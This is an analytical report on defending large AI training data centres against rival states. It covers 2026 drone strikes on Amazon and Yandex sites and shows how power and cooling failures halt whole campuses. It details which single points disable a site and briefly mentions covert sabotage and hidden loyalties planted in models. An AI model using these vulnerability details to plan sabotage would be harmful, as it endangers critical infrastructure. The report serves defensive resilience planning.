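# Protecting AI training infrastructure from attack and sabotage in a conflict between major powers

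## What a training site consists of and how a rival state could attack it

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A training run, the computation that produces a model, takes weeks or months. A fast network links the chips into a cluster so that they can work on the run together. The run produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the trained model.

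A training site of this kind costs tens of billions of dollars, cannot be moved, and depends on electricity, water and chips from outside. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats these inputs, along with data sets and skilled staff, as things a state can build up at home and degrade in a rival, by force or by quieter means. Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026 showed that at least one government already treats such buildings as targets. Defending a site is harder against a peer adversary, a rival state with comparable military, cyber and intelligence strength, which for American developers mostly means China.

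### Electricity, heat and data

Electricity reaches a large site from the public grid, from a power plant next door, or from both. Some developers begin with their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Grid power enters through a substation with power transformers, the heavy equipment that changes grid voltage to a level the site can use. (They have nothing to do with the neural network design of the same name.)

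If the power supply fails, uninterruptible power units carry the load briefly until diesel generators take over, but both are only stopgaps. US air-quality rules can limit a gigawatt of diesel generators to a few hours of running before much heavier permitting applies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that the backup at the largest new sites increasingly falls well short of peak load. A government could waive the air-quality rules in a war, but it could not supply the missing generators as quickly.

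Inside the halls, the chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. A standard rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which fans cannot remove fast enough, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the building. Outside, chillers and cooling towers, or chillers with large fans, release the heat into the air. This machinery has to stand in the open, and the substation and generators usually do too.

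Data moves on several networks at once. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, and a second network joins the racks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta extends that second network across several neighbouring buildings, because a cluster of more than 100,000 chips no longer fits in one. A signal between two buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta's engineers keep the groups of chips that communicate most in the same building.

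Storage systems feed training data to the chips and hold copies of the model saved during training. Optical fibre connects the site to the outside world. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the gateways through which data sets and users' requests arrive. Cutting the outside link would stop a site from answering users' questions, but a training run whose data is already on local disks could probably continue for some time.

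Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only IT power, which runs the computing hardware; cooling and other loads add roughly 20 to 40 percent. They are estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. A site may run many jobs for different users at once, so one training run may not use its full capacity.

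In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. Most of the spending is therefore on equipment in the chip halls, but that equipment can't run without power and cooling, so protecting the halls alone would not keep the site working.

### Why training needs many chips at once

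In each training step, the software divides a batch of data among groups of chips, and each group works out how the model's weights should change to fit its portion better. The groups then exchange these corrections, called gradients, add them up, and all apply the same update before the next step begins. A normal step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's system.

In most large systems, no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. When one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, cites a 16,000-chip cluster that had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A recurring Meta job on 32,000 chips lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time to failures. But at 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18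 minutes and a recovery that takes up to 10. If recovery takes the full 10 minutes, the job does useful work for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 percent of the time.

Their remedy is to split the cluster into replicas of several thousand chips, each training on its own share of the data. If a chip fails, only its replica drops out, and the others keep training while it catches up. In tests with about 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80 percent. The effect on the finished model's quality appeared small, but the engineers could test that on only 256 chips and had to extrapolate.

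It is less clear how much this helps against an attack, because the method deals with faults that strike one machine at a time. Replicas in separate buildings may share a substation, and if it fails they all stop together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they stand near each other, with 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb. Several buildings on such a campus can look redundant while depending on the same power supply.

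Running a finished model (inference) makes far looser demands on infrastructure than training does. Each copy of the model needs only a small part of a large cluster, and copies answer separate requests without exchanging gradients, so an operator can place them in many cities. If one site goes offline, users elsewhere may notice slower service, while losing a similar part of a synchronous cluster stops the training run. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) observes that companies build training sites in remote areas close to power plants and can put inference sites nearer to cities.

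Inference may also be easier to protect. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), operators can already use proven technology to build special sites that guard finished models against theft and tampering by advanced states. That claim does not extend to missile attacks or to the much larger clusters that training requires. Training and inference are also not wholly separate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that inference and continuing research appear to take a growing share of computing spending, so an attack on a large site would probably interrupt more than one training run.

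### What can survive

An attack can spare or destroy three different things: the model weights, the training run, and the capacity to train again.

The weights of a leading model are files that run to terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out but easy for the developer to copy. A developer that keeps a good copy in another region can lose the entire building and still have the model. Theft may still take away the developer's advantage, even if its own copy is intact. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, points out that weights representing hundreds of millions of dollars of work are cheap to use once stolen.

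An unfinished training run is harder to recover than a finished model. If an attack stops the run, the developer loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Resuming from that checkpoint also requires the training data, the software, a record of where the run had got to, and another cluster large enough to take over. If no such cluster exists, the run can't resume until someone builds one, even if the checkpoint is intact.

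Training again after an attack requires chips, buildings, power, cooling and people who can operate them, none of which can be restored from a backup file. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Some of those figures were still projections, and all of them were based on peacetime supply conditions.

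| Event | Model weights | Training run | Capacity to train again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings destroyed, copies held elsewhere | Survive | Resumes only on another cluster | Lost until rebuilt |
| Power lost, chip halls undamaged | Survive | Pauses at the last checkpoint | Idle until power returns |
| Weights and checkpoints corrupted, no clean copy | Lost | Lost | Intact |
| Weights copied by an intruder | Survive, but the rival has them too | Unaffected | Intact |

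### From espionage to wider hostilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. The ladder is part of the paper's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

Espionage, the mildest form of attack, damages nothing but reveals which projects matter and how far along they are. Defences against it looked weak in 2025. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that concluded that security at leading AI companies was improving but still fell far short of what would stop a state. The report relied partly on former insiders, and OpenAI told the magazine that the claims appeared out of date.

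The next level is covert sabotage, which is interference disguised as error, accident or poor performance. The attacker hopes that the developer will blame its own engineers. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks crude damage, such as making a model less capable or less reliable, as easier to achieve than giving it a sophisticated hidden loyalty to an outside party. Hendrycks and colleagues also place the theft of weights at this level, although theft does not harm the victim's training run.

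An overt cyberattack visibly disrupts a site or its power supply, so the victim knows that the fault was no accident, even if it cannot yet prove who was responsible. The next step up in escalation is a physical, or kinetic, attack, for example by drone, missile or explosive. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that states would probably not need it, since the lower steps should be enough. The highest step they describe is wider hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

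The rungs are ordered by the risk of war rather than the amount of damage. Months of undetected interference could do a developer more harm than a drone strike on an empty hall. The order also assumes that the attacker wants to stop an AI project but otherwise keep the peace. Such an attacker is considering a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, and has reason to use the least provocative method that works. In a war over something else, training sites could be among the targets of a first strike, the opening attack made before the defender has struck. A government that has already decided on war has much less reason to start with the lowest rungs.

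### What sets a peer adversary apart

Almost anyone can use many of the simpler methods. Lee reports that both criminals seeking money and sophisticated state groups attack data centres with ransomware, disruption and data theft. Individuals can also do physical damage. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024. The study defines a physical attack as the use of physical access by an individual or group to cause theft, espionage or localised damage. This definition covers an attack by an activist or a disgruntled employee, but not a missile strike by a state.

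RAND, a US research organisation, sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity and matches each with a level of security. The most capable attackers are set apart partly by their patience and access. IAPS warns that advanced states can tamper with hardware before it reaches the site, and that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical US networks undetected for months or years. A criminal gang that needs money quickly will rarely invest on that scale. IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that new AI data centres were not on course to withstand advanced state attackers.

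The rest of the difference is military. Iran has shown that a weaker state can damage data centres within its reach. A peer adversary can reach much further into the defender's territory, hit several sites at once, combine the strikes with cyberattacks, and attack again after the first repairs. It can also attack the factories and transport routes that repairs depend on. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, argue in a Modern War Institute analysis that American and Chinese sites get some protection from being on home soil, because only a very aggressive attack would reach them there. This seems right, but the protection comes from the attacker's fear of the consequences rather than from the buildings themselves.

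Fear of consequences restrains covert action too. *AI Integrity* says that states are the most likely to attack the integrity of AI models, and that diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation hold them back. Both restraints would weaken once a war had begun.

Published guidance does not yet cover the full range of such attacks. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave the perimeter, buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related effort.

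### Measuring resilience

Two numbers measure how well a developer or country withstands and recovers from an attack. The surviving share is the fraction of previously working computing capacity that still works afterwards. The reconstitution time is how long it takes to restore the rest. Chips count as working only if they have power, cooling and a network, so an undamaged data hall without electricity adds nothing to the surviving share.

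Assessing the damage from an attack requires both the share of computing capacity that survives and the time needed to restore the rest. If a share *s* survives and the remainder returns all at once after a time *T*, the loss equals (1 − *s*) × *T* of work at full capacity. A developer that loses one of two equal sites and takes two years to replace it loses the equivalent of a full year's computing, but can still use half its capacity throughout. A developer whose only site shuts down for six months and then recovers completely loses half as much computing in total, but can compute nothing during those months. The second developer is worse off in a crisis that lasts a few weeks, though the first is probably worse off in a competition that lasts years.

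A country might keep half its chips after an attack and still have no cluster large enough to continue its biggest training run, if the surviving chips are scattered among small sites. The useful figure is then the capacity that can still work on a single job. Meta's replicas illustrate surviving capacity and recovery time on a small scale: the share of replicas that keep training after a fault, and the minutes until the missing one rejoins.

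A long rebuild also does more harm in an industry growing this quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace held, a developer that lost the world's largest site and took 20 months to rebuild it at the same size would have a site with a quarter of the new record power.

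## What strikes on data centres did in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

In 2026 drones and missiles hit working data centres in two wars. Most of these sites belonged to cloud companies, which rent servers to other firms for their websites, databases and payment systems. Only two, both in Russia, held clusters known to have been used to train AI models, and those clusters were tiny compared with the ones leading developers now use. Almost all the figures for losses and recovery come from the operators, who had an incentive to reassure customers and shareholders.

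### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases, but it probably hit the data centres deliberately. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that on 11 March a news outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 facilities belonging to American technology companies that Iran planned to strike.

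The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted power delivery inside them. They also started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage, Amazon said in statements included in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The authorities cut electricity to one group of buildings because of the fire.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that are supposed to fail separately. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to lose one and keep running. When two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline, banking apps, financial platforms and corporate services failed. By mid-September Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of the three zones, and was still working to recover the other two.

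Early estimates of the damage were far too optimistic. SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026) cites first notices saying that restoration would take at least a day, although Amazon was already warning of a "prolonged" recovery by 2 March. CSIS called the damage moderate. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that one AWS site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later.

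After the first zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed in March, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so by April, when trouble in a second zone took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover what remained. The permanently lost data existed only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It is unclear how much was lost.

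Amazon told customers that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Reuters, as reproduced in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Separate availability zones protect well against a fire or power failure at one site but less well in a war, because all the zones in a small country are within reach of the same weapons. The customers who avoided losses were those with a copy in another region, and many made that copy only because the first strike gave them a few weeks' warning. A developer with valuable model weights should not count on any warning.

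It is still unclear how long recovery will take. Amazon promised news about the Emirates "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. Those dates may overstate how long the repairs themselves would take. In October Iran's security chief threatened to target data centres and their subsea cables if fighting resumed, and few companies would hurry to install new equipment under that threat. The Emirati government has relaxed its rules so that some organisations can keep their data abroad, and it is reportedly reviewing the plan for a much larger AI campus.

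### The bank in Tehran

Iran also lost a data centre on 11 March, when a strike hit a site in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the Revolutionary Guard and the regular army. Salary payments to parts of the military failed, and the bank's online services went down at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker or say what data Iran lost permanently or how long repairs took.

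The case is still relevant to how states choose targets, because the bank's data centre was also used to pay soldiers. That gave an attacker a military reason to hit a site that otherwise looked civilian. A company that trains models for a defence ministry could be in a similar position.

### Russian strikes on Ukraine

Russia began its campaign against Ukrainian data centres on 23 September. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, and attacked some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Most of the companies that reporters have named are hosting or telecoms firms, such as MiroHost and Datagroup, and some of the targets were in central Kyiv. Russia's defence ministry claimed the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Many observers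 saw the strikes as part of a wider campaign against Ukraine's economy that had also hit bridges, railways and warehouses.

Some of the data centres suspended work, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, citing Reuters. Two file-sharing sites also went offline for a while, affecting users abroad, because their servers were in damaged Ukrainian buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

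It is much harder to establish what Ukraine lost permanently and how long its repairs took. Journalists reporting in early October counted affected companies and outages rather than lost data, and the Ukrainian government has reason not to tell Russia which sites are working again. Ukraine may also have had less to lose than the number of strikes suggests, because it had already moved important data to cloud sites inside and outside the country. It is now moving some of its infrastructure underground.

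The Ukrainian case is probably most useful for what it shows about repeated attacks. Estimates of rebuilding time usually assume that the attack is over when repairs begin, but Ukrainian operators could not assume that, and neither could the owner of a training site in a long war.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

The response came within about two weeks. Between the nights of 7–8 and 10–11 October, drones hit three of the five large data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Yandex operates the country's main search engine, a taxi and food-delivery business, a payment service and a large cloud platform. President Zelensky did not claim the attacks outright, but said after the first one that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to strikes on its own data centres.

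The Sasovo site is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies defence firms, so the plant could have been the drones' target. But two more hits on Yandex sites within three days make it harder to believe that the whole series was aimed at other targets.

The fire at Sasovo shut down the whole site. Satellite images from 12 October show holes and soot on the western part of the roof, and analysts at the Russian outlet Agentstvo estimated that about a third of the building was damaged, as Channel 24's *Пошкоджено третину будівлі* reported. At Kaluga, Yandex's largest site, the drones disabled several modules but apparently left others working. The Vladimir site also shut down completely, and images in UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026) show damage to at least half of its buildings.

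Much of the structure was therefore still standing at the two sites that stopped completely. Fire crews may have needed the power turned off, and smoke or a damaged electricity supply can disable halls that no drone has hit, so roof damage alone is a poor guide to how much computing an attack has stopped.

### How the outages spread

Yandex said after the first strike that its main consumer services were still running, although many users complained of problems. The strike mostly affected cloud customers in the zone that depended on Sasovo. The websites of Russian Railways, a large property portal and several state news agencies had trouble, and Yandex advised customers to switch to other zones.

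The disruption was much wider after the third strike. Users had trouble ordering taxis and paying in shops, and a pizza chain could not take orders even inside its restaurants. Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia also had outages. This fits what a person familiar with Yandex's systems had told the Russian news site The Bell, as relayed in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. The person said Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services.

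Spare capacity explains the pattern. A company that serves millions of separate users can move the load from a failed site to its remaining sites until they are full, so the first loss causes little disruption but later ones cause a great deal. A large training run usually has no spare capacity to fall back on.

Some users of Yandex's data centres recovered quickly by moving to other companies' servers. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation tracks networks of fake social-media accounts that spread Russian propaganda. It found that those aimed at foreign readers were active again after about 12 hours, and those aimed at Ukrainians after two days, according to UA.News' *Российские бот-сети быстро возобновили работу после атак на дата-центры «Яндекса»*. The American internet company Cloudflare saw malicious traffic disappear from Yandex's cloud and return through other Russian hosts.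 The Ukrainian finding is more believable because it goes against Ukraine's interest, since Zelensky had suggested that the strikes reduced such activity. But fake accounts need little computing power and can run on almost any server, unlike training a large model.

### What Yandex lost and how it recovered

On 10 November Yandex said it had permanently lost 2.84 percent of customer data in its cloud. The company said the equipment holding this data was too badly damaged to recover it and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still turn them off. It has not disclosed how many customers lost data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have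 lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026), so some firms could have lost everything even though the overall percentage is small.

Yandex's file-storage service did better because it keeps copies of each file at different sites. Its engineers spent several weeks rebuilding racks of drives and piecing together fragments of damaged files. By 30 November users could reach 99.99 percent of their data again, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarised the 2 December broadcast in which the company gave these figures. If they are right, much of the equipment in the damaged buildings survived.

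Yandex's cloud business opened a new availability zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. It had its key services running again by 23 October, about two weeks after the first strike. Its normal service guarantees resumed on 19 November, after six weeks of emergency terms, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026).

Measured this way, Yandex recovered far faster than Amazon did in the Gulf, but the two companies were reporting on different things. Yandex's dates are for restoring services, which it did partly by opening capacity elsewhere in Russia. Amazon's customers also resumed work elsewhere, most of them long before September, while the damaged sites stayed mostly offline. The only estimate for the Yandex sites themselves is a preliminary one of up to six months, reported by UNN. A developer planning for recovery from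 an attack needs separate estimates of the time to move its work to surviving equipment and the time to rebuild what it lost.

Yandex's shares fell by about 3 percent after the attack on Sasovo, and on 29 October the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported. On 2 November President Putin ordered commercial data-centre operators to keep 10 percent of their capacity in reserve for a list of approved services. That reserve might keep payments and official websites running, but it could not have covered Yandex's loss of two of its five large sites and part of a third.

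Drones hit data centres belonging to two other Russian companies later in the month. On 14 October one struck a data centre at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so the strike interrupted no service and the bank lost only materials and time. On the night of 18 October another drone hit a data centre of VK, a social-media company, which said that its services stayed available.

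### The dispute over the training machines

Yandex trains its language models partly on three supercomputers. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. All three date from 2021 and use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of Western sanctions. Accounts conflict on whether the machines survived, which is the only question in any of these cases that bears directly on AI training.

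On 15 October Meduza republished an investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, under the title *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The four computing specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. They thought the cooling air could have carried soot onto the circuit boards even where flames had not reached the racks. Yandex gave its own account on 26 October.

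| | T-invariant and its specialists, 15 October | Yandex, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Probably serious damage from fire and smoke | Unharmed |
| Location | At the damaged sites | Already moved and being set up at new sites |
| Return to service | Months if cleaning is enough, years if chips need replacing | No date given |
| Basis | The type of cooling and the reported fires | The company's own statement |

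Each account has a weakness. The specialists reasoned from the design of the buildings and do not seem to have examined the machines. Yandex had examined them, but it had reason to sound confident because its third-quarter results were due three days later. On 8 October the company had been unable to say whether the equipment at Sasovo could be restored, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026).

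The satellite images do not show whether the two machines at Sasovo were damaged. If the visible damage covers a third of the building, both machines could have stood in the other two thirds, but an image of a roof cannot show where the racks were or how far the smoke travelled. Yandex's later announcement, in November, that some customer data was permanently lost makes its account slightly more credible, because a company hiding all its bad news would be unlikely to disclose that. "Unharmed" may also include machines that needed cleaning before anyone could switch them on again.

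Yandex's claim that its supercomputers survived is plausible but unconfirmed. Their return to service would be better evidence, but there seems to have been no report of one by early December. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) noted that the October announcement gave no restart date. According to Vedomosti's summary, the December broadcast covered file storage, cloud services, payments and taxis but not the supercomputers. That proves little, since the broadcast was about services for customers.

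Even if Yandex's supercomputers were undamaged, as the company claims, the strikes stopped them. Yandex said they would rejoin its infrastructure "once brought back online" (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). When it said this, they had been idle for more than two weeks, adding nothing to the company's surviving computing capacity. If they were still off during its December broadcast, they had been idle for more than seven weeks.

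Yandex may not have stopped training altogether. A Yandex executive said in September that the company trains models at night on some of the servers that answer users' questions during the day. After the strikes, those servers were presumably less available for training.

Yandex says that within 18 days of the first strike it had taken three clusters out of two damaged sites and begun setting them up elsewhere. It could move so quickly partly because the clusters are small. Their combined peak speed is about 70 petaflops, and Nvidia rates an A100 at just under 0.02 petaflops on the same kind of arithmetic, so together they probably contain somewhat fewer than 4,000 chips. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips would be a much bigger job, and a developer would first have to find another site with enough power and cooling.

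### How far this evidence reaches

None of the strikes hit a frontier training cluster. In November 2026 the two AI data centres with the most computing power had the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips between them, according to Epoch AI figures in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Even if each of the older, slower A100 chips in Yandex's three machines counted as an H100, the machines would have only about 0.2 percent of that total.

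The buildings were also smaller than the largest AI sites, which now run to about 1,000 megawatts. OBOZ.UA's *Пробитий дах і сліди пожежі* (2026) puts the capacity of Sasovo at 12 megawatts, and Yandex designed Kaluga for 63, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. The Wall Street Journal article argued that AI data centres are easier targets than the cloud sites in the Gulf because they are much larger. Their size does make them easier to find and to hit somewhere. But a drone that burns out one hall destroys a smaller share of a very large campus, as long as the other halls do not depend on the same power and cooling. The 2026 strikes cannot show which effect is stronger.

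The cases also give little evidence of how a strike would affect competition between leading AI developers. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, expected the strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is too far behind. Sberbank puts the gap at six to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university that Martin cites puts it at as much as three to five years. Losing a few thousand ageing chips hurts a country under sanctions, but it does not show how an American or Chinese developer would cope with losing its main site.

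In both the Gulf and Russia, the customers who permanently lost data were those without a usable copy outside the damaged equipment. Keeping such a copy should also protect finished model weights. There is no comparable evidence for unfinished training runs, because neither Yandex nor anyone else has reported whether a run was under way when the drones arrived, or whether it later resumed from a checkpoint.

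No attacker in these cases was a peer of the United States or China. Iran and Ukraine are much weaker. Russia comes closer, at least in missiles and nuclear weapons, but the results of its strikes are the least well documented. Iran kept two Amazon sites mostly offline for half a year, and Ukraine stopped two Yandex sites completely within four days. A peer adversary could probably do at least as much to an undefended site within its reach. These strikes do not show how well a site with strong air defences would hold out, or whether fear of retaliation would deter such an attack.

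## Power and cooling as the parts that stop a whole site

Drone strikes on Yandex's sites at Sasovo and Vladimir left much of the buildings standing but shut down both sites completely. A failed substation or pumping system can shut down a whole site because every hall may depend on it.

### What happens when grid power fails

Many grid failures begin as a dip in voltage that lasts less than a tenth of a second. A line short-circuits, the voltage falls over a wide area, and automatic switches disconnect the damaged line. After one such fault in the eastern United States in July 2024, repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six dips in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*, which summarises an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability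 standards for the grid. Local voltage during the dips was 25 to 40 percent of normal.

Servers can't get through a dip that deep on their own, so uninterruptible power units immediately supply them from batteries. In a centralised design, each unit typically serves a block of 2 to 5 megawatts, or 20 to 50 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. A single faulty unit can therefore cut power to enough chips to stop a synchronous training run.

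The batteries usually last minutes. Diesel generators normally start within seconds and can take over the load in about a minute. If enough start, computing continues as long as the fuel lasts; otherwise, the operator has to switch equipment off before the batteries run down. The largest new sites often have much less backup power than their peak load, so a long outage would probably stop training there even if every generator worked. The generators could still run the pumps, storage and network, which would let the chips cool safely and keep the last checkpoint accessible.

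After a short dip, the power units return to grid supply automatically. But some count disturbances, and after several in quick succession they keep the load on backup until an operator moves it back. When a much larger group of data centres left the grid in July 2026, the operators took up to 30 minutes to return, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides by the grid engineer Wharton (2026).

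A full shutdown takes longer to reverse because staff have to restore cooling before they switch on the servers, and they bring the servers back in stages so that the returning load does not disrupt the grid. Training software can restart from a checkpoint automatically, but only when enough chips are working again.

### How quickly chips overheat

A cooling failure can stop a site even faster than a power failure. If a cooling loop holds one litre of water per kilowatt of computing, and the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by one degree Celsius about every four seconds, or 20 degrees in less than a minute and a half. If the pumps stop too, the coolant stands still in the metal plates, and the chips can overheat within seconds.

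Modern chips slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure usually causes a sudden halt. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that it can also damage or destroy hardware. A tank of chilled water delays overheating. With 20 litres per kilowatt instead of one, the water takes 28 minutes to warm by about 20°C. A 100-megawatt site would need 2,000 cubic metres, somewhat less than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

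The pumps need battery power for this to work, and many operators reserve their batteries for the servers. Cooling machinery is also sensitive to voltage. A chiller that trips during a dip may need several minutes to restart, so a 60-millisecond disturbance could stop a site whose servers never lost power. In May 2026, NERC asked grid planners to model the motor drives of cooling equipment separately (*Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, 2026).

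Sites that cool by evaporation also need a steady supply of water. The American Security Project estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons (420 million litres) a year, and larger ones up to 5 million gallons a day. Much of this water comes from small municipal utilities and rural cooperatives with few technical staff. Losing the water main is less urgent than losing the pumps, because the cooling towers can run on stored water for a while. Operators can avoid most of this dependence by using closed loops and large fans, but these use more electricity, and the site may have to reduce computing on very hot days.

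### Grid, gas, diesel and batteries

A large grid protects a site well against the failure of any one power plant because hundreds of others share the load. It protects much less against damage to the last few kilometres of line or to the site's own substation. On-site gas turbines remove those weaknesses but introduce others.

| Supply | What it guards against | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Failure of a single power plant | Lines, a substation, and disturbances caused by other users |
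| On-site gas | Damage to the grid or a regional blackout | A pipeline, its compressors, and turbines that need parts and repair |
| Diesel generators | Loss of both grid and gas, while fuel lasts | Fuel tanks, a fire hazard, and deliveries by road |
| Batteries | Voltage dips and short gaps | A fire hazard, and a need for recharging |
| Grid and gas together, with batteries | Loss of either main source | More equipment, and switchgear where the sources meet |

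Natural gas is hard to store in quantity, so a site that runs on it needs the pipeline to work nearly all the time. Some pipelines use electric compressors, so a wide blackout can cut the gas supply too. Pipelines are also exposed to cyberattack. American Security Project reports that the FBI found a Chinese state campaign had penetrated roughly 200 American organisations, including 13 gas pipeline operators.

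Diesel is easier to store, but a generator produces only about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre, so a gigawatt of load needs about 250,000 litres an hour. A full day takes 6 million litres, or 200 tanker lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. That might be feasible for a day or two in peacetime. In a war the armed forces would want the same fuel and lorries, so an operator would do better to plan on using diesel only for the cooling, storage and control systems.

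Batteries can supplement the other power sources but can't replace them for long. Supplying a gigawatt for a day would take 24,000 megawatt-hours of storage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* suggests small nuclear reactors, geothermal plants or contracted renewable power with large-scale storage. The renewable option helps in an attack only if the storage is at the site, because a distant wind farm can't supply a data centre whose grid connection is down.

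A site that disconnects from the grid can also no longer rely on it to absorb changes in the site's load. When a training job stops, a few nearby turbines must absorb a sudden drop in demand that thousands of generators would share on the grid. Those turbines may shut down automatically, and most need some electricity to restart. An isolated site therefore needs batteries or a small diesel generator that can start the larger plant without outside power.

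On-site power can also cause problems for the grid. During the July 2026 disturbance, one data centre fed current back into the damaged line, according to the local utility's preliminary findings, which accompany Wharton's slides. Equipment that keeps on-site power separate from the grid is therefore as important as the generators.

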